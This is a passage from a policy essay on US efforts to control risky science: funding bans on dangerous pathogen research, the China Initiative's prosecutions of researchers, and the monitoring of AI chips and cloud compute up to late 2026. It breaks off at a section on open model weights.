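Even so, experts have disagreed widely about how dangerous the experiments are. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. They multiplied this by a range of possible death tolls to get an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that, with precautions like his, the work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, equivalent to once in 10,000 years, is more than three million times higher. The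 estimates differ largely because Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from other high-security laboratories, while Fouchier relied on the extra safeguards in his own.

### Funding pauses, 2014 to 2025

Accidents in 2014 strengthened the case for control. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That October the White House paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, if they might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects. NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, later let 10 of them resume.

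The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. The reviewers worked in private, so outsiders could not see why officials had judged an experiment safe. In 2018 the reviewers approved flu projects in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories, and the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it the following year.

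The Covid-19 pandemic reopened the argument, partly because the United States had helped pay for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the disease first appeared. In May 2024 the Biden administration extended special review to more experiments, though fewer than it had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an "A minus" but regretted that the public would still learn little about the risky projects.

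That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it within 120 days and suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Some researchers welcomed the order but worried that its vague wording could stop useful, fairly safe work, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the suspension halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

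### The 2026 funding ban

The replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Earlier policies had mostly required extra review of such work. The ban covers any disease-causing organism, not just those on a list. A separate provision bars funding for life science research in "countries of concern".

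Scientists must assess their own proposals and certify the result in writing. A new government review body examines borderline cases. Anyone whose experiment may unexpectedly meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to do so can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. An interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

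No official has to approve a paper before publication. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says that journals "could consider" stricter review of sensitive manuscripts and denies any intention to impede publishing. But its terms could still restrict publication, because agencies can make limits on sharing information a condition of a grant, and institutions must avoid releasing anything that compromises national security.

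Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

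NIH is meanwhile revising its ordinary laboratory safety rules through public consultation. It held regional meetings, published a draft in August 2026 and invited comments until October. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft would extend the rules to all biological hazards but reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. NIH is therefore handling accidents partly through normal politics and partly through a ban that began with an executive order.

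The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body is in place. The July policy sets two deadlines for that guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban has no expiry date. It does not cover privately funded research, which the government could ban only with a new law.

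## Research security and the China Initiative

The 2026 ban on funding life science in "countries of concern" comes from an older worry that foreign students and visiting scientists will take American knowledge home to a rival. In the early 1980s, when the rival was the Soviet Union, the government decided after a long study to leave most university research open, and that is still the official policy. When officials turned their attention to China in 2018, they mostly investigated researchers rather than restricting what they published.

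### The Corson report

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it directly useful to the military, but that "very little" of the loss came from universities or open publication. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the study, and Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. The panel found that Soviet intelligence had given assignments to some exchange visitors. It worried more about know-how, the practical skill that visitors pick up by working on a project for a long time.

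The panel weighed this leakage against the harm that controls would do. Restrictions would slow research and the training of engineers and cut Americans off from Soviet science. They would also fail eventually, because a determined government had many other ways to get the same information. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning that the country should stay ahead by discovering more. Aschenbrenner takes the opposite position on AI and accepts slower research to protect its results.

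The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

1. It is developing quickly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

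The fourth condition alone would exempt a lot of research from restriction, since restricting what a rival can learn elsewhere achieves little. Work that met all four conditions might still not need classification. For this small "gray area", the panel would let a contract bar citizens of designated countries from a project and give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel advised against using export law for this work.

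The report describes China mainly as a country that the United States was helping to modernise. The panel pointed out that the government's restrictions on Chinese students did not fit that policy.

### What NSDD-189 covers

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If the government wants to control the results of such research at a university or laboratory it funds, it must classify them. Agencies should decide whether to do so before they award the grant. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone.

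The directive has large gaps, however. Its definition leaves out proprietary research and industrial development, and its ban on other restrictions applies "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export law. Soon after Reagan signed the directive, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identified a loophole for further controls.

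Contracts can also take research outside the rule. Export regulations exempt university research only if the researchers are free to publish it. A university that lets a sponsor veto papers on security grounds gives up the exemption, and explaining the work to a foreign student in the same laboratory may then count as a deemed export that needs a licence. In 2009 a judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for exposing Chinese and Iranian students to data from an Air Force project on drones. In 2026 officials used a similar power in an order covering foreign staff at an AI company.

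NSDD-189 gives much less protection to researchers than to the information they produce. A scientist who publishes every result can still be prosecuted for failing to report a foreign job on a grant form.

### The case for the China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018. It was meant to protect American economic and military power from a claimed threat, that the Chinese state was stealing American technology to strengthen its own economy and armed forces. According to the Justice Department's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021), about 80% of economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of trade secret cases had some link to China. Lewis records in *Criminalizing China* that the FBI's director told senators in 2019 that the bureau had more than 1,000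 investigations of economic espionage and attempted theft of intellectual property, nearly all of which led to China.

Some of the theft was serious. A jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of attempting to steal trade secrets. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A scientist at an American petroleum company went to prison for taking information worth more than $1 billion. A married couple who worked as researchers at a children's hospital in Ohio conspired to steal and sell research on childhood diseases, and one of them received benefits from the Chinese government. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a system that combines hacking, insider theft and technology transfer disguised as collaboration.

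These cases justify a vigorous effort against theft, but they don't show that open science was a major source of it. Xu and the petroleum scientist targeted information that companies already kept secret, and the researchers in Ohio were convicted under ordinary trade secret law. Prosecutors could have brought all these cases without a special programme.

The Initiative also looked for what it called "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China might recruit to transfer technology. In 2020 John Demers, the department's head of national security, said he wanted prosecutors in each of the 94 federal districts to bring cases. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *The China Initiative* (2024) objects that he had no apparent reason to think such crimes were happening in every district. Prosecutors under pressure to find a case are likely to look for one that is easy to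 prove, and a false statement on a form seems easier to prove than spying.

### From espionage to undisclosed ties

Many of the academic cases concerned money or jobs in China that scientists had not reported to American funders. The government had legitimate reasons to care, because Chinese talent programmes paid scientists abroad to do some of their work in China, and a hidden contract could let someone collect two salaries for the same time or oblige them to share results. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology worth up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of lying to investigators about his ties and of tax offences. An Ohio professor of rheumatology received 37 months in prison after pleading guilty to false statements in a research fraud scheme.

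Other cases ended in dismissal or acquittal. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped five cases against Chinese researchers in two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). That September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors had accused of hiding a Chinese post while seeking NASA funding. Thomas (2022) reported for the American Institute of Physics that in January 2022 a judge dismissed all charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) after prosecutors concluded they could not sustain them.

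The Initiative's overall success rate is hard to calculate because the Justice Department never defined which cases belonged to it. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by the advocacy group APA Justice, counted 71 prosecutions on the official list in June 2021 and identified 24 scientists in 23 cases. That November the department removed at least 20 cases and added about four, without explanation.

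Bloomberg News, in an article carried by the South China Morning Post, analysed 50 indictments from the department's page. In the largest group, 19 cases (38%), prosecutors charged academics with fraud for not disclosing Chinese affiliations. They accused none of them of spying and had dropped almost half of the cases. Only 20% of the indictments alleged economic espionage, and most of those were unresolved. Some hacking defendants will probably never face trial because they live in China, so a low conviction rate is a poor measure of the evidence against them. The academics were mostly within reach of American courts, so the dropped cases are a better indication of how strong the evidence was.

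A study for the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American civic group, covered economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, it found that prosecutors had accused just under half of the defendants of stealing for China's benefit. This is well below the Justice Department's 80%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the department's covers only the charge of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The study also found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted. Charging them on weaker evidence would produce this pattern, though differences between the types of case might explain part of it.

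### Fear and departures among scientists

Xie, Lin and colleagues used a database of more than 200 million papers to find scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from the United States and later from another country (*Caught in the crossfire*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). They counted 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021, with the annual number rising from 900 to 2,621. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, puts the increase after the Initiative began at 75%.

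Departures were rising before 2018, and China was offering generous funding and prestigious posts. Between 2010 and 2021, annual departures to China roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760, and China's share of all departures rose from 48% to 67%. But departures to other countries also nearly doubled, from about 470 to 860, which China's offers cannot explain. Growth in the number of Chinese scientists working in America could account for some of both increases. The figures are consistent with the Initiative having pushed people out, but they cannot separate its effect from that of the pandemic or of worsening relations between the two countries.

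Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought of leaving the country. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 65% feared their Chinese collaborations would bring them under suspicion.

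The sample was not random, and an earlier version, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), warned that it might exaggerate the problem because worried scientists had more reason to answer. While 67% of respondents blamed federal investigations for feeling unsafe, nearly as many (65%) blamed anti-Asian hatred and violence. Even so, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

### Effects on research output

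NIH ran its own investigations alongside the Initiative. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% concerned China. Some of the scientists lost their grants or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, measured what happened to life scientists who had worked with China, whether or not NIH investigated them. One group of 35,140 lead researchers had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group, 78,086 researchers, had published with other foreigners in those years and with nobody in China up to 2018. The model is:

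log output = *b* × (ties to China × after 2018) + scientist effect + year effect + controls

The scientist effect removes lasting differences between individuals, and the year effect removes changes that affected everyone equally. The remaining term, *b*, measures the extra change among scientists with Chinese ties. Citations fell in both groups because recent papers have had less time to be cited. On the log scale, citations of biomedical papers fell by 0.97 in the China group and 0.88 in the other, a gap of 0.09, or roughly 9%. With the groups balanced for earlier productivity and ethnicity, the estimated loss was about 10% of citations but only 2% of papers.

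The pandemic could also explain the gap, because China closed its borders for longer than most countries. Jia and colleagues argue against this explanation because the gap opened in 2019, before Covid-19, and was wider in fields that depended more on NIH money. They could not tell whether the papers had become worse or other scientists had become less willing to cite them. Scientists who lose a Chinese co-author may also lose Chinese readers, which could explain part of the decline in citations even if the papers were just as good.

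Researchers did not replace lost Chinese partnerships with others. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed by Jia and colleagues said they had changed topics or avoided new projects with China, and some had depended on Chinese laboratories and equipment. Output also grew more slowly in the most affected fields in both the United States and China, and the relationship was steeper for China (a slope of 0.53, against 0.34 for the United States). The Corson panel was concerned with how fast American science itself advanced, whereas an official who cares only about America's lead might count this result as a success.

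### What ended in 2022

Matthew Olsen, Demers's successor, ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that grouping cases under its name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, but he maintained that real security concerns had driven the Initiative. His division would now supervise academic cases and ask whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether any omission mattered and whether the case affected national security. Scientists who corrected their records voluntarily would be less likely to face prosecution.

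Olsen still described China as a threat, saying that it "stands apart" from other hostile states and promising to be relentless against it. The change was therefore only a partial desecuritization, since the department gave up one way of responding to the threat but not the claim that it existed. Criminal trials had helped to force the change, because prosecutors had to prove their claims in public against a defence lawyer. The secret court that approved the collection of telephone records did not test the government's claims in this way.

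*Reports of the China Initiative's "Death" May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a review by the law firm Dechert, found a year later that the Justice Department had dropped the name and some of the more technical disclosure cases but was still prosecuting espionage and theft. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, described a shift towards civil penalties for researchers who hid foreign funding. NIH also continued its investigations. According to *Pandora's Box*, the NIH director acknowledged in 2024 that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers and promised to repair relations.

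Congress and the White House also made disclosure rules stricter and more uniform. A 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded research projects. The disclosure rules are closer to ordinary regulation than the Initiative was, because they specify in advance what scientists must report. They may also reduce the fear of honest mistakes that Xie and colleagues found.

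Visa limits also lasted. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military modernisation, and President Biden kept the ban. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

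### Attempts at revival

In September 2024 the House passed a bill to recreate the programme as the "CCP Initiative", after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take it up. In 2025 the House added a broader measure to the annual defence bill to deny federal research money to scientists who worked with certain Chinese institutions, but Congress dropped it from the final law after universities objected. By June 2026 another bill, to cut federal funding to universities with ties to the party, was gaining support in Congress (Rodriguez, 2026, *Bill to Defund Universities With CCP Ties Gains Momentum in Congress*). Such a rule would penalise joint research even if the scientists disclosed everything and published all their results.

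Investigators did not need a new law to investigate researchers with links to China. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, said in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reported that Fisher had seen a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including searches of homes and stops at the border. Fisher's account is weak evidence of the total number, because a defence lawyer sees only some of the cases and has clients to protect. Most of the investigations he described had not led to charges, so no court had yet tested the evidence behind them.

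## Monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing

Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI mainly by controlling chips, which officials can track more easily than scientists or papers. The first rules covered where chips went. A November 2026 rule also covers who rents their computing power, so data centres abroad now have to find out who owns their customers.

### Why governments control compute

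AI developers need data, algorithms and compute (the processing power used to train and run models). Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in minutes and send it anywhere, but chips are physical objects that officials can count, and very few firms make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

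Research on AI gave officials another reason to focus on chips. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how a series of studies found that models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute. Compute became a convenient single measure of how advanced a model was, which officials could write into a licence. Gupta and Reddie think officials then mistakenly went from believing that compute limits who can build the leading models to believing that it measures how dangerous a model is. No compute threshold would catch the small models that the Ukrainian military runs on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's data centre chips. Nor would one catch the set of images that someone in China has assembled for training a small model to find radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

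This objection works well against rules meant to stop battlefield AI, but less well against rules about the most capable general models, which still take enormous amounts of computing to train.

### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most far-reaching case for monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball, since nobody knew in advance that their materials would be hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

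If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them. Punishing them afterwards would be useless. Bostrom argues that states today have little ability to stop individuals in advance or to make one another cooperate, and that if invention continues under these conditions, devastation becomes extremely likely at some point. Halting technology or reforming everyone's motives seems hopeless, which leaves much better preventive policing and much stronger global governance. In an extreme version of such policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, computers examine the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious.

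Bostrom does not recommend building this now, and warns that even having the capacity for it is dangerous because a tyrant could take it over. He suggests designs in which several independent parties must agree before anyone sees the data, and each sees only what it needs. False alarms are another problem. If the computers wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent people, they would flag eight million, a thousand times the number of real attackers.

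The case for monitoring AI chips is that it is much less intrusive than monitoring people. As long as a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of chips to train, a government can watch a few dozen companies and leave everyone else alone. But Bostrom's black ball is dangerous because it takes few resources to make. If a handful of chips were enough to train a dangerous model, monitoring large data centres would miss it, and monitoring small ones as well would come much closer to watching everyone.

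Bostrom wants to protect humanity, whereas the American rules on chips are mostly meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and their designers have borrowed little from his safeguards.

### How the monitoring works

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send China chips that exceed certain limits on processing power and connection speed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a year later the department extended the requirement to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Sending chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence too. The process gives the government a record of large buyers and what they say they want the chips for.

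**Training thresholds.** The reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, the leading chip at the time, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so the sum is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $140 million. A university laboratory with a single eight-chip server would need almost a thousand years to do the same amount of computation. No publicly known model had used this much compute when Biden signed the order.

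Someone who rents computing power from a cloud company never handles a chip, so a licence on the chip contains no information about them. The company can ask who they are, as a bank does when someone opens an account, and can check who owns a corporate customer.

To check a chip's location, a server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables seldom run straight and equipment adds delay. A server in Singapore that received such a reply could rule out mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away. A server in Taipei would need a much faster reply to do so, because the Chinese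 coast is less than 200 km away.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell most countries apart but not to identify a building. The method also fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because another machine can then respond to the checks in its place.

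**Workload classification.** A cloud company can use billing records, power use and network traffic to guess what a customer is doing without reading any files. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, whereas answering users' questions produces demand that rises and falls with the time of day. The guess is less reliable for smaller jobs, and some scientific simulations look much like training. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact method, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check a sample of snapshots against the developer's account of the training run, without the developer having to publish either.

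### From the 2023 order to the AI Diffusion Rule

Besides reporting large training runs, companies covered by Biden's order had to describe how they protected their models' weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of computing clusters at least as powerful as about 100,000 H100s running at full speed also had to report the clusters' locations. Only a few companies came near either threshold. The requirements lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

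Biden's officials also proposed a rule on cloud customers in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, keep names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and tell the government when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyber-attacks. The idea came from an order Trump signed in January 2021 about foreign hackers who rented American servers. The rule would have covered accounts of any size, including free trials, so a student in Brazil who rented a small server for a website would have had to show identification. Companies would also have had to ask every customer whether they were foreign, since they can't otherwise tell. Biden left office without finalizing the rule.

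Its broadest measure came in its last week. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. The United States and 18 close allies kept fairly free access, embargoed countries remained largely shut out, and most other countries got a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Buyers of fewer than about 1,700 a year did not count towards the quota. The rule also controlled the weights of some models, and cloud companies that trained a model for a foreign customer were expected to ask whether the customer would export it, 

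as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The department complained that the rule burdened industry and damaged relations with other countries. Gupta and Reddie point out that it did not discuss the weapons risks the rule was meant to reduce. They conclude that officials could bargain over the threshold like any other commercial matter because nobody had defined the danger precisely.

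The bargaining continued in December 2025, when Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) published in January, capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. They also required the buyer to screen its own cloud customers. Licence applicants had to list remote users linked to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, which meant that the American government was asking companies in China for information about their customers.

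### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The older controls had a large gap because they did not cover renting out computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that this was not an export and confirmed the decision in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

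The bureau closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre abroad will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China or another embargoed country. The rule presents such access as a threat to American national security, because advanced models could help a rival to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

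"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800 points (990 × 16), and the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed in the earlier example, that many chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The new rule therefore covers far smaller users than the 2023 order did, but only those with ties to an embargoed country.

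Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that operators must count computing power across data centres that work as a single network. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. To comply, an operator has to know who owns its customers and how much computing power each one uses.

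An operator may also need to know what its customers are doing. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for online shoppers, because the bureau thinks they are less dangerous. An operator that relies on this exemption needs some evidence that its customer is running a recommender system, so the rule implicitly requires a form of workload classification.

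The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau said it had never enforced. But it also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The government gave up worldwide quotas but kept or restored most of the monitoring aimed at China.

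### Smuggling and Nvidia's own monitoring

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had left the company and was back by the end of the month. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators were examining whether chips had gone to China unlawfully, and that the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian companies. In December, Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

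The scale of smuggling is very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The low figure would be a minor problem, but the high figure would be enough for several frontier training runs. Smuggling is also not the only way Chinese companies could get computing power. Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November, and Chinese companies have trained strong models on chips that the rules allowed them to buy.

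Nvidia has begun to monitor its customers itself. On 30 November it said that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and the timing of messages to check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia has not announced a start date for the requirement.

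Other demands are known only from press reports. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds must also hand over lists of their customers and say how much capacity each needs. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

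A government that wanted such customer lists would normally need a rule or a court order, which a company could challenge. But a neocloud that objects to Nvidia's terms can only go without chips while its competitors expand. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want the lists, because they show where demand is growing.

### Location checks in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. That August, as the idea gained support, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, warned against putting "kill switches" and back doors into chips, and compared them to the Clipper chip of 1993. The comparison is fair for a mechanism that lets an outsider disable a chip, since a hacker might learn to use it too. It is much weaker for a location check, because the chip only has to answer a timed message, and this gives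 nobody control over the chip or access to its data.

By December 2026 the act was one of three chip measures that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act in its current form would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December.

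### Could chip monitoring become mass surveillance?

The measures differ a great deal in how many people they affect.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Information collected | Smallest user affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order (revoked) | Developers of the largest models | Training runs, security, safety tests | About 29,000 chips for 100 days |
| Cloud identity rule (proposed) | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Identity, payment details, internet addresses | Anyone renting a server |
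| AI Diffusion Rule (abolished) | Chip buyers in most countries | Orders, counted against quotas | About 1,700 chips a year for the quotas |
| November 2026 rule (in force) | Data centres abroad and their customers with ties to embargoed countries | Ownership, amount and sometimes type of use | About 760 chips |
| Nvidia's requirements (announced or reported) | Neoclouds outside the United States and their customers | Chip data, location, customer lists | No published minimum |
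| Chip Security Act (pending) | Holders of advanced chips abroad | Location or inventory | Possibly a single chip |

None of these measures requires reading customers' files or messages, and most of the information they collect is about companies and machines. The NSA's telephone programme, by contrast, collected nearly everyone's records before anyone was a suspect. The cloud identity rule is technically the simplest measure, but it comes closest to the NSA programme because only it would routinely collect personal details from ordinary people. A government worried about large models could exempt everyone who rents fewer than, say, a hundred chips and lose almost no useful information.

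Any such minimum becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability in language models halves about every eight months. Even if it halved only once a year, a model that once took 2.9 million chip-days would take about 2,800 after ten years, or eight chips running for a year. To keep watching that level of ability, officials would have to lower the threshold a thousandfold, and would end up monitoring small companies and university departments. If they watched only the largest models, the number of companies would stay small, but they would miss new models as capable as older dangerous ones. The choice depends on whether defences against older models improve as fast as those models become cheaper to train.

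Compliance costs can also push out smaller users long before officials take an interest in them. Gupta and Reddie note that small laboratories often cannot afford the compliance staff, secure buildings and outside evaluators that large companies can. A neocloud facing penalties for mistakes may refuse customers whose ownership is hard to check, and many of those will be small firms and researchers with Chinese names or partners. Grant rules similarly led some scientists to avoid Chinese colleagues.

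Once a company holds customer records, other agencies can ask for them. Foreign customers of cloud companies are the kind of people American intelligence agencies target under Section 702. A narrower design would leave agencies less to request. For example, a location check could report only whether a chip is in its permitted country, and a cloud company could tell the government that a customer had crossed a threshold without handing over its whole customer list. The November rule leaves much of this to be decided in practice. Because the 12 million threshold is set by regulation, the Commerce Department can lower it without a vote in Congress.

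## Open model weights and published AI research

Chip controls affect who can train a powerful model. Once trained, the model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy. An American rule of January 2025 required a company to get a licence before sending the secret weights of a very large model to a single customer in most countries, but not before posting them on a public website, where anyone in China could download them.

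### The exemption for published information

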